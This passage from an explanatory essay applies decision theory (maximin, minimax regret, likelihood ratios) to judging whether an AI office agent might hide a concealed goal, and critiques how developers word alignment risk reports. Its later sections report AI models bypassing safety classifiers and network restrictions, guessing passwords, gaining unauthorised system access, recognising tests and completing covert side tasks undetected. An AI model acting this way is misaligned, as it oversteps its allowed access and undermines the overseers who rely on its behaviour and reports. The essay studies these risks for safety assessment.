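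Quotas alone would not have achieved this. Fudenberg and Liang prove that if the AI's information is unrestricted, each unit of gain in the best case comes with a loss of one unit in the worst case, whatever quotas the designer sets. Restricting information can improve this tradeoff, but the restriction should be one-sided. In groups where treatment usually fails, the designer should let the AI identify patients who would clearly benefit and limit its ability to identify those who would clearly be harmed. In groups where treatment usually works, the designer should do the reverse.

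They also find that the designer should use the AI only in groups where the share of patients helped by treatment is within some cutoff of one half, and treat everyone or no one in the other groups. As the designer puts more weight on the worst case, the groups furthest from one half are the first to lose the AI. In their example, treatment helps 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75 and 1/10 of the oldest group, so the designer stops using the AI for the oldest patients first and the youngest last.

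This is because the information restriction protects some groups better than others. The guaranteed chance of benefit can't exceed the group's average. In the youngest group it can be as high as 4/9, so even the worst choice of patients loses only 1/9 per person treated. In the oldest group it can't exceed 1/10, so the worst choice loses at least 8/10 per person treated.

An employer could use similar safeguards for an office agent that approves expense claims. In a category where most claims are invalid, the employer could fix the number of approvals and hide details that clearly mark a claim as fraudulent, while leaving those that clearly mark it as valid. These measures limit the damage without revealing the agent's goal. However, the model is simpler than real delegation. Fudenberg and Liang point out that it involves a single round of decisions and an AI that is either completely aligned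 or completely misaligned.

### Whether the weight is a prior in disguise

A weight on the worst case may look like a way to avoid stating a prior. For the choice between releasing the office agent and holding it back, it is equivalent to one. The weighted payoff of release is

η × (−20) + (1 − η) × 1 = 1 − 21η,

so the developer releases the agent only if η is below 1/21. This is the expected-payoff calculation with η in place of the concealed share. A developer who uses a weight of 3% makes the same choice as one who believes that the concealed share is 3%, and should expect the same demand to justify the number.

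The equivalence fails when the actions have different worst cases. Suppose the developer could also scrap the agent, which would waste 1 if the agent had the intended goal and nothing if it had the concealed one. The worst case for scrapping is the intended goal. A weight of 3% would then act as a 3% probability of the concealed goal when the developer evaluated release and as a 97% probability of it when the developer evaluated scrapping, so no single prior fits both evaluations.

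A weight can also express caution, separately from belief. According to Fudenberg and Liang, the AI adviser in Dworczak and Smolin's 2026 model is truthful with a *known* probability, and the decision-maker still weighs the best case against the worst. In Fudenberg and Liang's own model, η covers doubts about the data as well as about the AI's goal. *Friend or Foe* (2025), an earlier version, has an appendix where a lottery chooses between the most and least favourable relationships in the data. The lottery's odds would be a prior over those relationships.

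If the weight represents caution, the rule doesn't specify how the developer should change it after a clean probe. One solution is to update a range of priors on the probe's result and then apply the weight to the two ends of the range. For the range of 0.2% to 5.0%, the developer would release the agent if the weight on the pessimistic end were below about 95%. Maximin corresponds to a weight of 100%, and minimax regret over the priors to a weight of 50%. The two rules therefore differ in how much weight they give the pessimistic end, which the probe cannot determine.

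### Committing to a rule before the data

So far the developer has looked at the results and then chosen an action. The developer could instead choose a complete plan before seeing the results, such as releasing the agent only if the probe gives no alarm. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this approach, and Manski explains how to apply minimax regret to it. For each goal, the developer averages the plan's payoff over the results that could occur and compares that average with the best achievable payoff.

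Suppose the developer considers using one, two or three probes with independent errors, each with the earlier error rates (20% missed, 5% false alarms).

| Plan | Regret if intended | Regret if concealed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold back | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Release if one probe is clean | 0.05 | 4 | 4 |
| Release if two probes are clean | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Release if three probes are clean | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

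The regret of 4 is a 20% chance of missing the concealed goal times a loss of 20. Relying on a single probe is therefore worse than always holding back, even though its error rates would look acceptable in a medical trial, where researchers conventionally allow a 5% chance of a false positive and a 10% to 20% chance of a false negative. Manski objects that these conventions ignore how much harm each error does.

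With two or three probes, the plan to release after clean results is better than always holding back. It lets the developer learn from the probes without stating any prior over the goals, which the developer could not do by applying minimax regret after the results. But the developer has to keep to the plan. Someone who recalculated after three clean results, using only the two goals that remained possible, would hold the agent back. The plan would also fail if the probes all missed the same concealed goals, because the regret under the concealed goal would then stay at 4.

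A Bayesian with a single prior never faces this conflict, because the plan that is best before seeing the data always includes the action that is best after seeing them. With a set of priors, the planned action and the best action after seeing the data can differ. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Cheaheon Lim gives an example in which this difference makes informative data look harmful.

A government is considering a policy that has been studied elsewhere. The effect there was either +2 or −2, with equal probability, and the effect at home differs from it by at most 1. The government also believes that the effect at home is zero on average. So if the expected effect at home is *t* when the effect elsewhere was +2, it must be −*t* when the effect elsewhere was −2, where *t* can be anything from 1 to 3. Before the government sees the study, the plan to adopt the policy whatever the study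 finds has an expected value of 0 under every prior in its set.

Now suppose the study is perfectly reliable. After a bad finding, the worst expected effect is −3, from the prior with *t* = 3. After a good finding, it is +1, from the prior with *t* = 1. The average of these worst cases is −1, so the same plan now looks harmful. If the study is right with probability *p*, the average is −(2*p* − 1), which gets worse as the study gets more reliable. The study has no effect on how well the policy works. The average falls because it combines worst cases from two different priors. A single prior with −3 in the bad case and +1 in the good case would have an average effect of −1, which the government had excluded.

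Even if nobody would adopt a policy regardless of the findings, the same problem can distort a sensible decision. Suppose the office agent came from one of two equally likely training procedures, and a log records which. The assessor believes that the concealed share averages 4% across the two procedures, but the share for either one could be anywhere from 0% to 8%. Without the log, release has an expected payoff of 0.16 under every prior, so maximin favours release. After reading the log, the assessor has to allow for a share of 8% whichever procedure was used. The worst expected payoff is then −0.68, so maximin favours holding back. A developer who follows maximin should therefore leave the log unread.

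Lim proves when this can't happen. The assessor needs one fixed prior for the reduced-form parameter and a separate set of ways to divide belief within each identified set, and must allow every combination. Lim calls this partially identified ambiguity. If all the priors predict the data equally well, and some technical conditions hold, averaging the sets of posteriors gives back the original set of priors exactly when that set has this form. Choosing after seeing the data then never brings in priors that the assessor had excluded, and more informative data are never worth less.

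Full ambiguity meets the condition. So do contaminated sets and neighbourhoods, if the assessor keeps the prior on the reduced-form parameter fixed and varies only the beliefs within each identified set. The belief that the shares for two training procedures average 4% doesn't meet it, because it links the two shares. The assessor could instead allow 0% to 8% for each procedure separately. Maximin would then favour holding the system back both before and after reading the log, but the assessor would have to give up a belief that may be well founded. Or the assessor could keep the belief and commit to a plan before reading the log. Lim treats planning as the benchmark, and argues that people should choose after seeing the data only if their priors meet the condition.

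Choosing afterwards is often more convenient than planning in advance. Kitagawa and Martinalli choose afterwards because an advance plan is typically harder to compute, and they accept losing a guarantee. The guarantee is that, under standard conditions, no other plan does at least as well as the best advance plan in every case and better in some.

Lim's theorem applies to clean tests of the office agent, because the results would be the same under the intended and concealed goals. It doesn't apply to the probe, because the probability of a clean result varies across the priors, from 94% with a concealed share of 1% to 80% with a share of 20%. The developer can still directly compare deciding before the probe with deciding after its result. Over that range of priors, the plan to release only after a clean result has a worst expected payoff of −0.04, so maximin favours holding back when the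 developer decides in advance, and it also does so after a clean result. Minimax regret over the priors favours release after a clean result in both cases.

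## Writing the safety conclusion

The developer of the office agent also has to explain its conclusion to auditors, regulators and customers, who may start from different priors and stand to lose different amounts. Suppose the agent has passed 1,000 tests, enough to rule out the visible proxy goal. It has also had one clean result from the earlier probe, which misses 20% of concealed goals and falsely flags 5% of systems with the intended goal. The developer would describe this evidence differently under each framework.

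### Three wordings of one record

A developer who reports bounds could write:

> The system broke no rule in 1,000 tests. We assume that at least 90% of situations in use resemble these tests, and that the system behaves the same way in them. Under these assumptions, its violation rate in use is at most 10.3%, with 95% confidence. These results do not show whether its goal is the intended one or a concealed one.

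A reader who thinks that only 80% of use resembles the tests can replace the 10.3% bound with 20.2%. A reader who gives the concealed goal a 40% probability can calculate an expected violation rate of about 4%. Neither reader learns anything from the probe's clean result, because it doesn't change the bound. If the second reader had the probe's error rates, they could lower the 40% to 12.3% and the expected violation rate to 1.2%.

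A developer with a single prior could write:

> We put the probability of a concealed goal at 3.4% and expect a violation rate of 0.34% in use. Only the probe's clean result lowered this probability from 14.3%. That earlier figure was a judgement that our clean tests could not have corrected. We considered only the intended goal, the visible proxy and the concealed goal.

The reader who started at 40% can calculate the strength of the evidence by dividing the developer's odds after the probe by the odds before it, which gives 0.21. Multiplying their own odds by 0.21 gives 12.3%, as before. This works only because the developer published both probabilities. A developer who started at 3.4% and never used a probe could also report 3.4%, and so could one who started at 50% and had much stronger evidence.

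With a set of priors, the wording could be:

> The developer, the auditor and the regulator agree that the probability of a concealed goal was between 1% and 20% before the probe. Updating every prior in that interval on the clean result gives a range of 0.2% to 5.0%. The interval is a judgement, and some published estimates lie outside it. With no limits on the prior, the range would be 0% to 100%.

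Readers whose prior is inside the interval know their answer is inside the range. Other readers can recover the same factor of 0.21 by comparing the odds at the upper ends, 20% and 5.0%. This calculation would mislead them if the range also covered doubt about the probe. The earlier range of 0.2% to 13.6% used a miss rate of 20% for the lower end and 60% for the upper end, so the odds changed by a factor of 0.21 at the lower end and 0.63 at the upper end.

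### Reporting the evidence and the stakes

Readers who disagree about the prior can all use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under the concealed goal divided by its probability under the intended goal. They can then compare their answer with the break-even share from the release decision. The developer could add two sentences to any of the wordings above:

> The likelihood ratio for the concealed goal against the intended one is 1 for our clean tests and 0.21 for our clean probe. If release gains 1 under the intended goal and loses 20 under the concealed goal, its expected payoff is positive when the probability of the concealed goal is below 4.8%.

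| Reader's probability before testing, given one of these two goals | After 1,000 clean tests | After the clean probe | Choice with the higher expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.02% | Release |
| 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.3% | Release |
| 14.3% | 14.3% | 3.4% | Release |
| 25% | 25% | 6.6% | Hold back |
| 50% | 50% | 17.4% | Hold back |

The two numbers can also be combined. Release has a positive expected payoff after the probe if the reader's odds before it were below

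(gain ÷ loss) ÷ likelihood ratio = (1/20) ÷ 0.21 = 0.24,

which is a probability of about 19%. Readers then only have to decide which side of 19% they were on, which is easier than defending an exact prior. A customer whose agent pays invoices and could lose 200 can put that loss into the formula and get a limit of 2.3%.

The likelihood ratio is less objective than it looks. The imagined trial of the probe allowed a miss rate of up to 34%, which would lower the limit of 19% to about 12%. The ratio also depends on which concealed goals are considered, because the probe may detect some kinds more easily than others. If it detects 80% of goals of most kinds but never detects one kind that makes up a tenth of the total, the ratio is 0.29. If that kind makes up half, the ratio is 0.63. A single ratio for all concealed goals therefore depends on a prior over the kinds of goal. The developer can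 address this by giving a separate ratio for each kind that a reader might worry about.

### Writing for an audience that disagrees

Classical statistical theory judges an estimate as if everyone had to act on it. Andrews and Shapiro (2021), in *A Model of Scientific Communication*, analyse the case where each reader combines a published report with their own prior and chooses their own action. The best report in one case can be worse than an alternative in the other.

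Their first example is a trial of a deworming drug. Everyone agrees that the drug cannot make children gain less weight, but the estimated effect may be negative by chance. If governments had to set a subsidy equal to the published estimate, the researchers should change negative estimates to zero, because zero is always closer to the truth. Governments that can choose their own subsidies would be worse off, because a very negative estimate is stronger evidence against a large benefit than a slightly negative one, and changing both to zero hides the difference. In practice, researchers seem to write for readers who make their own decisions. In a small 1996 trial, children who took the drug gained 0.9 kg on average and those on a placebo gained 1.0 kg, and the researchers published both figures.

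Andrews and Shapiro prove that making a report coarser never helps any reader who is free to choose, and that it hurts a reader who would have acted differently on the full report. Suppose the office agent's probe gives a score, and the developer calls any score below a threshold clean:

| Score | Probability if concealed | Probability if intended | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4% | 80% | 0.05 |
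| Just below the threshold | 16% | 15% | 1.07 |
| Either (reported as "clean") | 20% | 95% | 0.21 |

A reader who started at 20% would move to 1.2% after a very low score and to 21% after a borderline one. If the developer reported only "clean", the reader would move to 5.0% in both cases.

A second example is a medical trial in which every treatment does equally well. If doctors had to follow the published recommendation, the analyst should pick a treatment at random, since any treatment is better than none. But a random pick hides the tie, so a report that the trial was inconclusive is more useful to doctors who have their own views. Andrews and Shapiro cite UpToDate, a publisher of clinical advice, which tells doctors that no antidepressant of a common type is clearly superior and that the choice depends on other factors, such as the patient's preferences. Clean tests also produce a tie,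 between the intended and concealed goals, so a developer should report it and leave readers to apply their own priors.

An exception applies to a developer who wants to minimise the largest expected loss any reader faces. If the audience's set of priors includes every mixture of its members, and some technical conditions hold, the recommendation that would be best if readers had to follow it also achieves this aim when they are free to choose. Extra detail would not reduce the loss for the reader who is hardest to help, though it could still help others. A recommendation may also be enough when one body decides for everyone, as when a regulator approves or blocks a release.

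The theory assumes that the analyst has no conflict of interest and chooses a reporting rule before seeing the data. A developer with a product to sell may violate both assumptions. Suppose it runs five probes with independent errors and publishes one clean result if it gets any. A system with the concealed goal would produce at least one clean result 67% of the time, and a system with the intended goal almost always would, so the published result has a likelihood ratio of 0.67. A reader who didn't know about the other probes would use the single-probe ratio of 0.21.

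Readers can also lose by adopting somebody else's posterior. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors* (2026) derives limits on the loss when an analyst publishes an approximate posterior and readers treat it as exact. A poor choice of prior can also cause a loss. Before the probe, a customer whose own probability was 1.4% would expect a payoff of 0.70 from release. If the customer adopted the developer's 14.3%, they would hold the agent back and give up that expected payoff.

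### How one developer words alignment risk

Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk that its models will act against the company's intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk very low, and the company repeated that rating for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, also rated the risk very low. The company raised the rating to low in its August 2026 risk report and repeated the new rating in September in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

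| Models | Rating |
|---|---|
| Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |

These ratings are about harm, so they depend on a model's capabilities and the safeguards around it as well as on its goal. In its assessment of Opus 4.6, Anthropic also made a claim about the goal itself: it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals". A reader who thinks the safeguards are good could accept the rating and still doubt that claim.

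For Opus 5, Anthropic based the rating mainly on records of behaviour. When it monitored internal use, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. In one case, an earlier version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, not pursuing a goal of its own. It found no long-term strategic deception. It also reported that the model often recognised tests. It thought this was unlikely to have undermined the overall conclusions, partly because its audits had used real company code and real sandboxes (isolated computing environments).

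In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic made "Prior expectations" the first claim in its case about sabotage. It based them on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard researchers have found it to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models on purpose. For Opus 5, the company wrote that its "background expectations" were largely unchanged and referred readers to two earlier documents. Stating the prior is better than hiding it, but the Opus 5 card's section on alignment risk gives no probability for it. A reader with a different prior therefore cannot separate the company's expectations from its evidence.

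### When a clean record counts as evidence

The office agent's clean tests have a likelihood ratio of 1 because a system with the concealed goal never reveals it in a test. A real system might be worse at hiding its goal. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's most important claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. If so, a model with a dangerous goal would probably have left signs of it, and a clean record is evidence against such a goal.

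A calculation shows how much depends on this claim. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a system with a dangerous hidden goal would be too clumsy to hide it, and that monitoring would catch 95% of clumsy systems. The probability of a clean record under such a goal is then

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.

If systems with the intended goal always have clean records, the likelihood ratio is also 0.24, and a clean record lowers a prior of 14.3% to 3.8%. If the assessor is only 50% sure that the system would be clumsy, the ratio rises to 0.525, and the same record lowers the same prior only to 8.0%, about twice the assessed risk.

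Something similar may explain the higher rating in the August report, which Anthropic attributed to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In July, the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and in August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The September card also describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

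The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low. The outlet concludes that the change in rating reflects uncertainty and not new evidence. But an incident that makes monitoring look less reliable is new evidence, because it changes how much a clean record should count. A reader cannot tell from the words "low" and "very low" whether the company changed its prior, its view of its own evidence or its estimate of the damage.

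A search for past incidents needs a detection rate too, because it can miss some. Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 evaluation transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents it reported in July. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. When Anthropic scanned those in August, it found a fourth incident, from January.

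Two criticisms of the ratings apply more widely. First, the August report breaks expected harm into several kinds and, for most of them, multiplies factors it describes as "low", "very low" or "somewhat low". Two "low" factors multiply to 1% if the reader takes "low" to mean 10%, but to 0.01% if the reader takes it to mean 1%. Second, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Opus 4.8 inherited its rating because it did not advance on Mythos Preview's capabilities. Lower capability is a good reason to expect less damage, and perhaps less skilful concealment, but it is not direct evidence about the newer model's goals, since training could have given the two models different ones.

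### Standards for risk reports

Laws in California and New York require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but leave them much discretion over what to report. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose a common reporting standard, under which developers would discuss whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to become the most important, because very capable models in wide use may have the other two.

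They recommend gathering evidence about motive from "honeypot" tests, which give a model an apparently unmonitored chance to misbehave, and from records of reward hacking, studies of the model's internal states and logs of misbehaviour in real use. Each kind of evidence would be easier to weigh with a likelihood ratio. If a system with a concealed goal recognised 90% of honeypots and misbehaved in the rest, one test without misbehaviour would have a ratio of 0.9. Ten such tests would have a combined ratio of about 0.35 if they were independent, but the ratio could stay near 0.9 if the system recognised all ten by the same cue.

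Delaney and colleagues also want reports to give the strongest counterarguments, explain any missing evidence and put bounds on uncertainty where possible. They consider false precision worse than acknowledged uncertainty, much as Manski does in criticizing incredible certitude. Their general reporting standards do not ask for a prior, but a developer who puts a narrow bound on the probability of a concealed goal has used a prior or a set of priors, and should have to publish it.

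Even when a report is clear, the person who reads it has to understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that the person who approves a system sign a statement of what they do and do not understand about the safety argument. The statement would need evidence that the person can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They tried the method on an imagined robotics company considering an AI coding agent that might be scheming. They devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone.

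### How readers interpret words and ranges

Experiments outside AI suggest that readers do not take verbal ratings as their writers intend. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. In a 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, members of the public read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities they conveyed. The estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended, but they moved closer to the official meanings when the sentences gave a numerical range next to the words.

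Evidence from other topics suggests that giving ranges would reduce trust in a developer only slightly. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on topics such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those shown the statement noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words rather than numbers.

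Together, the studies support writing "very low (0.2% to 5.0%)" instead of "very low". Neither study tested ranges that come from a set of priors, so it is unclear whether readers would understand that this one does. Regulators may also read more carefully than the general public.

### Common faults and a reviewer's checklist

Some faults are easy to miss because every number in the sentence is correct.

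| Faulty wording | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The system passed 1,000 tests, so a concealed goal is very unlikely." | A system with the concealed goal would also have passed. | "The tests do not distinguish the concealed goal from the intended one." |
| "The probability of a concealed goal is 0.2% to 5.0%." | Readers cannot tell whether the range covers their own prior. | "For priors of 1% to 20%, the probability after the probe is 0.2% to 5.0%." |
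| "The violation rate is at most 10.3%, so the system's goal is close to the intended one." | A system with the concealed goal stays within this bound. | "The violation rate is at most 10.3%, whichever of the two goals the system has." |
| "The system is no more capable than the last one, so its goal is no more dangerous." | Capability limits the damage a goal can do, but does not reveal the goal. | "The system could do no more damage than the last one. We assess its goal separately." |

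A reviewer can look for these faults and others by working through a safety claim in this order:

1. Decide whether the claim is about the goal, the violation rate or the expected harm, and set aside evidence that bears only on the others.
2. List the goals that the developer considered. Add one that would pass every test, such as a goal that leads to violations only after a certain date, and see whether the conclusion survives.
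3. For each result, ask how probable it would have been if the system had the most dangerous goal on the list. If it would have been just as probable as under the intended goal, give it no weight in choosing between them.
4. Find the prior or the set of priors, and the reason for it. If the developer refers to an earlier report, check that the reason still applies to the new system.
5. Ask how the developer measured the error rates of its probes and audits, on how many systems, and whether researchers had planted the goals.
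6. Ask how many tests, probes and searches the developer ran, including any it did not publish, and whether it decided what to report before seeing the results.
7. Check whose gains and losses the break-even share includes. Harm to people outside the company may be missing.
8. Double the prior odds of a concealed goal and recalculate. For the first assessor, this raises the probability after the clean probe from 3.4% to 6.6%, which reverses the decision to release.
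9. Ask the person who will approve the release how another 1,000 clean tests would change the probability of a concealed goal. Someone who expects it to fall has misunderstood the evidence.
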